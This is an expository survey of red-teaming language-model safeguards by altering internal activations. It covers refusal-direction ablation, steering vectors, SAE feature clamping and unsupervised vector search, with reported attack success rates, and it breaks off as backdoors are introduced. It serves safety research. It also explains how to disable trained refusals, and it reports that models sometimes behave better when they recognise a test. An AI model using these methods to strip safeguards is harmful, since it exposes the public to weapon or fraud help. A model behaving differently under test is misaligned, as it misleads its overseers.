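# Automated Search over a Language Model's Internal Activations as a Way to Red-Team Its Safeguards

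## What does it mean to test a model's safeguards from the inside?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one to the public add safeguards, meaning anything meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or a fraud. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make such a system fail, to find its weaknesses before somebody exploits them. In most red-teaming of language models, a person or a program writes many prompts and keeps those that draw a harmful answer. Another method leaves the prompt unchanged and uses a program to alter the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, searching for alterations that make the safeguards fail.

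### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (usually) several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector they received. If xₗ is the vector for one token after layer l, then

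xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

where Attnₗ and MLPₗ are the two outputs at that layer. Written out from the bottom, the vector at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything that the components below have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the habit of analysing transformers in terms of it goes back largely to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, explain that for a fixed input it mostly reweights the terms of the sum.)

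An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Someone who controls the computation can pause it after a layer, change the activation, and let the model continue. This is an internal intervention, and it requires no retraining or change to the prompt. Because the model's components only add to the residual stream, a vector added at layer 10 stays in the sum that later layers compute with, unless a later component cancels it.

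### What there is to test

Developers rely mainly on two kinds of safeguard, and an internal intervention bears on them very differently.

In refusal training, the developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further to decline harmful requests. Refusals then come from the same weights and residual stream as everything else the model does. An external filter is a separate program, anything from a list of forbidden phrases to a second language model, that checks the prompt before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. Barez and colleagues point out that a filter does not change the model's own behaviour.

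A change to the residual stream can switch off a trained refusal, but an output filter still receives the finished text and can block it. A search that scores the model without the filter therefore tests refusal training. To test the whole product, the search would have to run the filter as well and count only the answers that get through. This distinction disappears for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights and run the model without the filter.

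There is also reason to expect that refusal training in particular leaves a mechanism that an internal search could find. Barez and colleagues report an argument from earlier work that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a model's capabilities without removing them. If that is right, the harmful knowledge is still in the weights, and an internal search would look for the part of the computation that holds it back. If the developer had instead kept the dangerous material out of the training data, the search might still stop the model from refusing, but the answer would contain little of use.

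### Red-teaming with text

An input-space attack changes only the text a model receives. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, in which an attacker rewords or disguises a harmful request until the model answers it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or other material that the model reads while working for someone else.

Programs now do much of this work. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's automated red-teamer, a language model that drafts an attack, sends it to the target through a tool, revises it using the target's response and often a judge's feedback, and then submits its best version. It does not read or alter the target's activations. Some older methods do use the target's internals, following gradients (the rates at which the output changes with the input) to build a string of characters that overcomes the target's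 refusal. The resulting attack is still text, so these methods also count as input-space attacks.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a judge, normally another language model, rates as answered. The rate depends a good deal on how many tries the attacker gets. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as broken if at least one attack on it succeeds. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, divide the number of harmful responses by the number of all responses. Suppose an attacker makes 20 attempts on each of 100 requests and gets exactly one harmful answer to each. The rate is 100% by the first method and 5% by the second. Both methods are valid, but their results can't be meaningfully compared with each other.

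Prompt testing cannot rule out bad behaviour. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who do this research, describes one common view of the work as an open-ended search for failures across an unbounded space of prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behaviour the model has, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. More testing can raise this bound, but it cannot show that the model does nothing worse. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, and their outputs alone may not reveal this.

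### Three ways to change an activation

**Adding a vector.** The simplest intervention, steering, adds a chosen vector v to the activation x, multiplied by a strength α:

x′ = x + αv

A common way to get v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. But v can be any vector, including a random one. The effect of a given strength α depends on the size of the existing activations, so Korznikov and colleagues give v a length of 1 and set α to between 0.25 and 2 times the average length of an activation at that layer.

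**Removing a direction.** Directional ablation takes out whatever the activation contains along one direction. Let r̂ be a vector of length 1. The product r̂ᵀx (multiply matching entries, then sum) measures how far x extends along r̂, and subtracting that much of r̂ leaves none:

x′ = x − (r̂ᵀx) r̂

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, remove the refusal direction from the residual stream at every layer and token, so that no later component can write it back. When adding a vector instead, they do so at only one layer.

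A three-dimensional example shows how the two operations differ. If x = (2, 1, 3) and the direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, then the component of x along r̂ is 0.6·2 + 0.8·1 + 0·3 = 2.

- Adding r̂ with strength 5 gives (2, 1, 3) + (3, 4, 0) = (5, 5, 3). The component along r̂ has gone from 2 to 7, and the length of the whole vector has roughly doubled, from 3.7 to 7.7.
- Removing r̂ gives (2, 1, 3) − 2·(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3). The component along r̂ is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the length has fallen a little, to 3.2.

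A second token has activation (4, −3, 1). Its component along r̂ is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so removal leaves it unchanged. Addition shifts it by the same amount as the first token, to (7, 1, 1). Removal therefore changes only activations that contain the direction, while addition changes every activation and, at high strengths, is the more obvious way to damage a model. Removal can also cause problems, because ordinary text may sit well away from zero along r̂, which would make zero an unusual value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes the general point that the new vector is not guaranteed to land somewhere meaningful in activation space.

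**Raising or clamping a feature.** The third intervention needs a dictionary of directions, which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train on activations recorded from the model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = σ(W x + b)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

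Here W, b, c and the vectors dᵢ are learned. The function σ sets negative entries to zero or, in some designs, keeps only the k largest. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + β‖z‖₁, the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the total size of z. The penalty forces the network to rebuild each activation from few entries. As a result, many entries respond to one recognisable thing, such as text in Portuguese, and researchers label them by looking at the passages that activate them most. Each entry is a feature, zᵢ is its current level and dᵢ is its direction in the residual stream. A plausible label does not prove that the model uses the feature the way the label suggests. Barez and colleagues list this gap among the standard pitfalls.

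To intervene, one sets zᵢ to some chosen level s, decodes, and puts the result back into the stream. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) used this procedure on a model with seven billion parameters, clamping 20 features at once at the middle layer. The drawback is that x̂ is never quite x, so the swap brings in the SAE's own errors along with the intended change. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by using the feature's direction as an ordinary steering vector. The same trick works for clamping. Changing one level from zᵢ to s changes the decoder's output by (s − zᵢ)dᵢ and nothing else, so one can add just that to the original activation:

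x′ = x + (s − zᵢ)dᵢ

In the example above, suppose r̂ is a feature's direction and the encoder gives the feature a value of 2 on the first token and 0 on the second. Clamping the feature to 7 adds 5r̂ at the first token and 7r̂ at the second. Raising the feature by a fixed amount would add the same multiple of r̂ at both, which is plain steering.

### Stating the search

What turns these operations into red-teaming is a program that tries many of them and keeps score. It needs a set A of allowed interventions. One member of A might be "add this vector at layer 16 with strength 4", and another "clamp these three features to these levels". It needs harmful test requests and a judge to rate the answers. And it needs some measure of how much the intervention disturbs behaviour that has nothing to do with the safeguard. In general form, the program looks for the intervention a in A that makes

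S(a) − λ·K(a)

as large as possible, where S(a) is the attack success rate with the intervention in place, K(a) is the disturbance on ordinary prompts, and λ sets how much success the searcher will give up to avoid a given amount of disturbance.

Without the second term, the search could return useless results. A model that can no longer form sentences does not refuse anything, so a crude judge that checks only for phrases of apology will score its safeguards as fully broken. Better judges reduce this problem. Arditi and colleagues combine a phrase check with a classifier for harmful content, and Korznikov and colleagues instruct their judge to count incoherent text as safe. But an intervention might still produce harmful answers only by damaging the model generally, which would be little evidence about the safeguard in particular.

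The usual measure of disturbance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If P gives the original model's probabilities for the next token and Q gives those of the altered model, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · ln( P(t) / Q(t) )

with the sum running over all tokens t. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they part. Say the original model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If the intervention shifts these to 0.89 and 0.11, the divergence is about 0.0005. If it shifts them to an even 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. Since P supplies the weights, the measure is harshest on an intervention that makes the original model's favoured tokens unlikely. K(a) is the average of this quantity over a set of harmless prompts. It has to be harmless prompts, because on the harmful ones a change in behaviour is the whole aim.

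Searching A is difficult because of its size. Directions in a space of several thousand dimensions form a continuum, which an SAE reduces to a finite but long list. *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 131,072 features for a single layer of Google's Gemma 2 model. Testing each feature once, at one strength, on 100 requests would take 13 million answers, and there are about 8.6 billion pairs of features. A searcher therefore has to sample, follow gradients, or learn from earlier attempts where to look next.

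### Who can run it, and what a result means to them

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that attacks on activations generally require direct access to the inference process or to the model's hidden states. This requirement divides the people who might care about such a search into those who have that access and those who don't.

Outside auditors can work with a model's internal activations only if the developer grants them access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (sending queries and reading outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the internals) and white-box access, which includes the ability to change activations. They say grey-box access also allows some attacks of this type. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for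 "appropriate" access without defining it. On their reading, black-box access meets the Code's "best practice" standard, while white-box access falls under "more innovative" methods. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to internals as highly limited in practice. A developer can let auditors change activations through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can do anything to the model that its developer can, with no one watching. If they find a change to the activations that defeats the safeguards, they can attack by running the model with that change applied. They can also retrain the weights. Che and colleagues call both methods model tampering attacks, meaning attacks that alter a model's activations or weights instead of its input.

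An outsider who can only send text to a hosted model can do none of this, and the value of the search is much less clear in that case. An intervention that defeats the refusal matters to an outsider only if some prompt can produce a similar internal state, or at least if models that are vulnerable to one kind of attack also tend to be vulnerable to the other. Che and colleagues defend the idea by analogy with safety engineering, where a building must withstand loads several times greater than it will meet in use. The analogy is imperfect because an overloaded floor bears more of the same force it bears every day, while an added vector may push the activations into a region that no text would ever reach. A developer might learn nothing from a failure there about what users can do.

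Red-teamers testing an open-weight model don't need to show that a prompt could do the same damage as a change to its activations. They do need to show this for a hosted model, so the case for searching its activations depends on two empirical questions: whether the search finds weaknesses that prompt testing misses, and whether a user who can only send prompts could eventually reach them.

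## What do refusal directions show about how safeguards can fail?

A chat model's refusals can depend on a very small part of what it computes. The best-known evidence is the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations whose removal can stop the model from refusing. Later work found that a model can have several such directions, and that some refusals persist whichever one is removed.

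### One direction from two averages

Arditi and colleagues ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded its activations at the template tokens, the fixed text that a chat program inserts between the user's request and the model's reply. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not begun to answer. They subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one to get a candidate direction, a method called difference-in-means. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual prompts, such as their topic or length, and the subtraction keeps whatever separates the two sets.

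Each combination of layer and token gives one candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens yields 160. The researchers tested every candidate on 32 more prompts of each kind, looking for one that stopped refusals when removed, caused them when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little. So even this method ended in a small search, over a short list of candidates already computed from the averages.

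"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a direction in each model's internal activations that affects whether it refuses a request. The paper covers 13 open models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test set. Removing the direction stopped most of these refusals and led to answers that a separate classifier rated unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

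On the 159 requests from HarmBench, a second test set, the attack success rate for Qwen 7B rose from 7% to 79%. For Llama-2 7B it rose from 0% to only 23%, but it reached 80% when the researchers left out the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Someone running a downloaded model can do the same. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that their content did not fully explain the difference between 23% and 80%.

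The models kept nearly all of their general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on exam questions, science questions and school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 percentage points. But scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics models learn to refuse.

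Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof. They did not show that the direction they found was the best or only one. They also left open what the direction represents, since a vector that separates harmful from harmless prompts might equally represent "harm", "danger" or refusal.

### Searching by gradient descent

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced the subtraction with a search. They start from a random vector r, leave the model's weights alone, and adjust r in small steps to reduce a loss made of three terms:

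L = λ₁·L_answer + λ₂·L_refuse + λ₃·L_retain

The first term, L_answer, is the attack. It is small when the model, with r removed, gives a high probability to the opening of a harmful answer, which the researchers supply as 30 tokens of target text. They use this probability instead of the more natural measure, a judge's verdict on the finished answer, because a verdict of "harmful" or "safe" usually stays the same when r moves slightly and so provides no gradient to follow.

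L_refuse is small when adding r to the model's activations on a harmless request makes a refusal likely. Removing a direction might stop refusals only because it disrupts something that refusing needs. L_refuse makes such accidents less likely by requiring the same direction to produce refusals when added.

L_retain is the KL divergence on harmless requests after removing r. It limits the side effects, as K(a) does in the general search objective.

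The researchers compared the two methods on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The searched directions worked about as well as the difference-in-means directions when removed, and better on average when subtracted, although the search's loss function doesn't include subtraction. The clearest gain was in side effects. TruthfulQA scores fell about 40% less on average with the searched directions than with difference-in-means. Gemma 2 2B lost 4.4 points instead of 8.0, while Qwen 2.5 3B hardly benefited, losing 2.7 instead of 3.0. So part of the damage from removing refusal was due to an imprecise direction. For the Qwen 2.5 models, most of the difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large for them to be usable.

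The same losses can also show how much room there is for different answers. Instead of one vector, the researchers looked for a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

r = c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + … + c_N b_N, with no cᵢ negative,

controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is a cone. With N = 2 it contains every direction in the quarter-turn from b₁ to b₂. Negative coefficients are out because adding −b₁ would work against refusal.

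Every model tested had cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions, which were checked by drawing 256 directions at random from each cone. The weakest directions in a cone became much weaker as its dimension grew, and this happened at lower dimensions in small models. That may be because small models have a narrower residual stream, which has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B version of Qwen 2.5 and 5,120 in the 14B version.

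### When are two directions independent?

The directions in a cone might be different ways of disturbing the same computation, so a cone does not by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. The fact that b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular does not rule this out. Removing one leaves the component along the other unchanged at the point of removal, but later layers compute with what remains and can change that component.

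Removing one direction from a model's activations can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are perpendicular. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along r and 2 along a perpendicular direction v, and the next layer adds half of the v component to r. The r component normally becomes 3 + 1 = 4, but if v is removed first, it stays at 3. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models when they removed either the difference-in-means direction or a perpendicular direction found by search. In both cases, the other direction became weaker in later layers.

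They therefore proposed a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. It is defined using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer. In practice, the researchers add a fourth term to the loss that penalises such changes at the last token of harmful prompts.

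Even under this constraint, they found several refusal directions, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of those found earlier. Each defeated refusals far more often than a random vector did, though each new direction succeeded less often than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than using the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

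This is reasonable evidence for more than one mechanism, but the researchers acknowledge a weakness. They produced the target texts for every search by applying the original difference-in-means direction, so all the searches aimed at the same kind of answer and may have missed mechanisms that would have led to other kinds.

They also showed that a prompt can affect at least one of the new directions. Using an existing gradient method, which required access to the model's internals, they found strings of characters that reduced the model's activation along that direction when appended to harmful requests. These strings bypassed refusals 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did.

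### Is one direction enough?

A tester can need only one direction to control refusal and still have many to choose from, so the existence of many refusal directions need not contradict the original claim that a single one mediates refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) measures how many dimensions a tester needs to control a behaviour, meaning the smallest number beyond which extra dimensions bring little improvement. For ordinary safety refusals in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one dimension was enough. Several extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well.

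The result was very different when the refusal came from an instruction. The researchers told the models to decline every request, including harmless ones, and then tried to undo this by removing up to five dimensions at once. This had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed the refusals but also made the text incoherent. Removing the safety directions had little effect on these refusals. A model may therefore refuse through different internal routes, and a test that breaks one of them gives little information about the others.

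In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of reasons for refusing. They divided refusals into 11 categories, including crime, hate speech, professional advice, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

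Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The style of the refusals differed. One direction led the model to stress that it was not human, another to say that it lacked information, and another to give moral objections. In the main results, the steering was so strong that Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts, whichever direction the researchers added. These results alone would prove little, because nearly all directions that make a model refuse everything will look alike. But the researchers found the same trade-off with weaker steering.

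For red-teaming, removing these directions matters more than adding them, because an attacker wants refusals to stop. The effect of removal differed greatly between categories. The researchers pooled the harmful prompts from different categories that a model originally refused, removed one direction, and counted how many of those prompts the model no longer refused.

| Model | Directions from a single category | Direction from all 11 categories mixed |
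|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

In Gemma, the best single-category direction unlocked 14% of the prompts and the mixed direction unlocked 81%. Both were calculated the same way, but from different examples. The gap suggests that the categories share a component that a direction from any one category captures poorly. Joad and colleagues also write that removing a general safety direction makes refusals collapse across the safety categories. That is hard to reconcile with their table, in which that direction unlocks only 2% to 14% of the pool.

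Their analysis with sparse autoencoders supports the same conclusion. In Gemma and Llama, a small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, while a larger number were tied to particular subjects or styles. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety have separate directions, and that adding either one also affects the reason the model gives.

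### Recognising harm without refusing

These directions all concern whether a model refuses. A safeguard can also fail earlier, if the model does not represent a request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template token before the reply.

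The informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the template they grouped mainly by whether the model refused. So when the model answered a harmful request, its activations first resembled those for other harmful requests and then those for other requests it answered.

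Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one at the first point gives a harmfulness direction. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse a harmless request, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish them. They appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". It tended to switch to "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction, but generally still answered "No" when they added the refusal direction.

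The test has a confound, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word of refusal. A direction that only made "No" more likely would produce the same result, whatever happened to the model's assessment of harm. A reader raised a version of this problem under the researchers' online summary, also called *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly elicits words of refusal and that its effect depends on the context. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the assessment of harm unchanged.

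Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the replies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first run reversed 23%, but a more careful run that matched the direction's strength to random control vectors reversed none.

Still, the distinction helps explain some failures that testers have found with prompts. Zhao and colleagues report that certain jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong. Their detector, which reads the harmfulness signal directly, correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks of Qwen2, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model.

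Translation can cause both kinds of failure. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated harmful requests into 17 other languages. The attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was about 8% in the languages with the most training data and over 70% in those with less. They counted a reply as a success if a classifier did not label it a refusal, so the figures may include some useless answers. They also trained probes (simple classifiers) to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations. For languages such as Turkish and Hindi, the probes worked well even where attacks succeeded, so the information about harm was present but did not lead to a refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes' accuracy fell towards chance in the later layers, which suggests that the model was losing the information.

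The format of a question can also keep it from triggering a refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) posed each question from a benchmark of hazardous scientific knowledge both as an open question and as multiple choice. Models that often refused the open version almost never refused the multiple-choice version, and they chose the right letter about as often on questions they had refused in open form as on those they had answered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for often-refused questions had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of about 0.11 in the open version and about 0.035 in multiple choice, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-8B.

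To cover these cases, a tester needs at least two kinds of search. One is for ways to stop a refusal after the model has represented the request as harmful, and the other is for ways to keep the model from representing it as harmful at all. The two failures may also need different repairs. *HARC* (2026), for instance, describes a training method that links the harmfulness and refusal directions.

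### Newer models and models that reason

The original result has held up better in some newer models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from three models and tested them on a held-out set of harmful requests. Refusals fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The removal also lowered Llama's accuracy on a test of moral judgement from 75% to 60%, whereas removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. Llama's refusal direction therefore seems to carry some of the information that the model uses for moral questions in general.

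How the tester removes the direction also matters. The zero for OLMo-3 came from editing the model's weights. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the direction from the activations at the output of a single layer, 17 of 100 harmful requests went from refused to answered, and 33 went from answered to refused. If removing the direction fails to stop refusals, the cause may be the tester's method, so the failure is poor evidence that the model is robust.

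Results for models released since then vary by family. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. After direction-based removal, the newer model's refusal rate in each pair ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it.

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, and this text becomes part of the input to everything they write afterwards. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that removed refusal. The best direction that kept the output coherent reversed 4% of refusals. Another direction stopped 88%, but only by making the output incoherent.

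Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, examined the role of the reasoning text. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal under different conditions, using 100 harmful requests that the model refuses.

| Steering while the model answers | Reasoning text | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
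| Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| No | Copied from a steered run | 48% |

Steering worked better without the original reasoning, so that reasoning evidently helped to keep the refusal in place. When the model could write new reasoning under steering, nearly all of the refusals disappeared. The new reasoning still undid almost half of the refusals after the researchers switched the steering off. A search that holds the reasoning fixed would therefore badly understate the weakness, and would miss that the reasoning text can itself undo refusals. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar effect in a very small test, where inserting reasoning that favoured compliance reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat.

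Yang and colleagues tested only one model, a Llama model retrained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model. Its 94% result and the 4% result for GPT-OSS-20B come from different interventions on differently trained models, so they do not show how vulnerable reasoning models are in general. The results also depend on how responses are scored. On 50 hand-labelled responses, a check for typical apology phrases recognised only 36% of the refusals, so a search using that check would have counted many refusals as successful attacks.

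Refusal can occupy more than one dimension in reasoning models too. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found multi-dimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 3 within seconds, which makes it practical to look for several directions rather than just one.

### What follows for a tester

If a developer finds a refusal direction and retrains the model until removing it no longer disables refusal, an attacker may still succeed by removing a different direction. This is an inference from the work of Wollschläger and colleagues, who showed that independent directions barely affect one another in a fixed model but did not repair one and then test the rest. Retraining might strengthen several at once. To find out, the developer would need to run the search again on the repaired model, because testing only the old direction would not show whether removing others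 still works.

The choice of examples limits the search even more. Difference-in-means returns whatever separates the two sets of prompts, so prompts about crime and violence give a direction for refusing those topics, in the language of the prompts and at the layer the researcher examined. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) illustrates the limits of language and layer. The refusal direction for Belarusian closely matched the English one, but at the layer used for English, the direction for Bashkir was almost perpendicular to it. Bashkir's refusal signal peaked five to ten layers later, so a tester who took the English direction and layer as standard would have missed it.

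Gradient descent relaxes some of these limits because it can work at any layer and does not depend on averages, but the tester still has to define success. If success means a harmful answer to a request that the model normally refuses, the search is directed at turning off refusal, not at making the model follow instructions hidden in a file or deceive its user. To find a failure that nobody has described in advance, a search has to start without labelled examples, for instance from random vectors. The tester must then work out what each change to the activations has done.

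## What turns up when directions are random or learned without a target?

Some searches begin with no example of the failure they might find. Researchers have trained vectors only to change a model's later activations as much as possible, and have also drawn vectors at random. Both methods have produced vectors that weaken refusals. But the two best-known studies seem to disagree about random vectors. One found them uninteresting, while the other found that they regularly make models answer harmful requests.

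### Training a vector to change as much as possible

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack and Turner (2024) add a vector v to the residual stream at an early layer and measure how much this changes the activations at a later layer. They adjust v in small steps to make the change as large as possible, while keeping the length of v fixed at R. The procedure needs no judge, target text or contrasting sets of prompts.

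Let zᵢₜ(v) be the later activation for token t of prompt i with the vector added, and zᵢₜ(0) the same activation without it. The search maximises

F(v) = Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖zᵢₜ(v) − zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), with ‖v‖ = R

The sums run over prompts and tokens, though one prompt can be enough. The researcher chooses the exponents p and q. A higher p favours vectors whose effect falls on a few tokens. For example, if one vector moves the activations of two tokens by 3 each and another moves only one token's activation, by 4, then with p = 2 and q = 1 the first scores 18 and the second 16. Raising p to 4 changes the scores to 162 and 256. A high p also makes F almost flat at the start, when the differences are tiny, and setting q equal to p corrects for this.

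The search here tries only to maximize disturbance, with the fixed length as the sole limit, whereas the general form given earlier treats disturbance as a cost and weighs it against success.

Mack and Turner hypothesize that such a search can find something useful because trained networks damp most small perturbations. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random vector hardly overlaps with any particular direction that the later layers use, so its effect tends to fade. If a vector of modest length still causes a large change many layers later, it probably points along directions that those layers respond to.

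If R, the length of the vector, is too small, the output barely changes, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. In most of the cases they tried, Mack and Turner found a length in between that clearly changed the output but kept it fluent. They found it by hand, so the search was only partly automatic. They suggest that a shorter vector, with more computing time, is better for finding the model's most important directions, while a longer one gives more varied but less meaningful results.

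F has many local maxima, and training from different random starting points leads to different vectors. Mack and Turner often also required the vectors in a batch to be perpendicular to one another, which helps keep them from producing the same behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder is trained on a large body of recorded activations and may miss a direction that matters only in rare situations. Training a vector with this method on one unusual prompt might uncover that direction, but the vector has no label, so somebody has to read the steered output to learn what it does.

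### Thirty-two vectors and one refusal

For a red-teaming trial, Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a single request that the model normally refuses, for help making a weapon. Most only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model answer as if the question were about a game, Minecraft in one case and Dungeons & Dragons in the other. Another two led to answers about the real world.

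Mack and Turner then checked whether the two real-world vectors had any effect beyond the request used in training. In longer conversations, the model steered with either vector also responded to requests about other weapons. It tended to drift into fantasy role-play with one vector and into talk of simulations with the other, but reminders brought it back on topic.

When they subtracted one of the vectors instead of adding it, the model refused to explain how to bake a pie or tie shoelaces, saying this would be dangerous. Subtracting the other had a weaker effect. The model claimed not to know how to tie shoelaces but still gave a pie recipe, in Chinese. So at least one of the vectors behaves much like a refusal direction, suppressing refusals when added and causing them when subtracted. Arditi and colleagues computed such a direction from hundreds of labelled instructions, while Mack and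 Turner needed one prompt and a person to read 32 answers.

The game vectors generalised too. With the Minecraft vector, the model treated "How can I tame a cat?" as a question about the game. It also gave a wrong answer about taming wolves in Minecraft, although the unsteered model answered correctly when asked about the game directly. The vector had set a coherent context but also damaged some of the model's knowledge. These conversations cannot settle how to tell behaviour that was already in the model from an effect of the intervention.

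This is an existence proof based on one request and a few transcripts, with no attack success rate. Mack and Turner later found that they had used a non-standard chat format. When they started over with the standard format, one of the first four vectors produced the Minecraft behaviour and another weakened refusals, which suggests that the result did not depend on the format.

### Planted backdoors

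A search without a target is most attractive when nobody knows what the bad behaviour is. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a certain trigger. An auditor who knows the behaviour can look for the trigger or train the behaviour away. Mack and Turner wanted a method that required knowing neither the behaviour nor the trigger.

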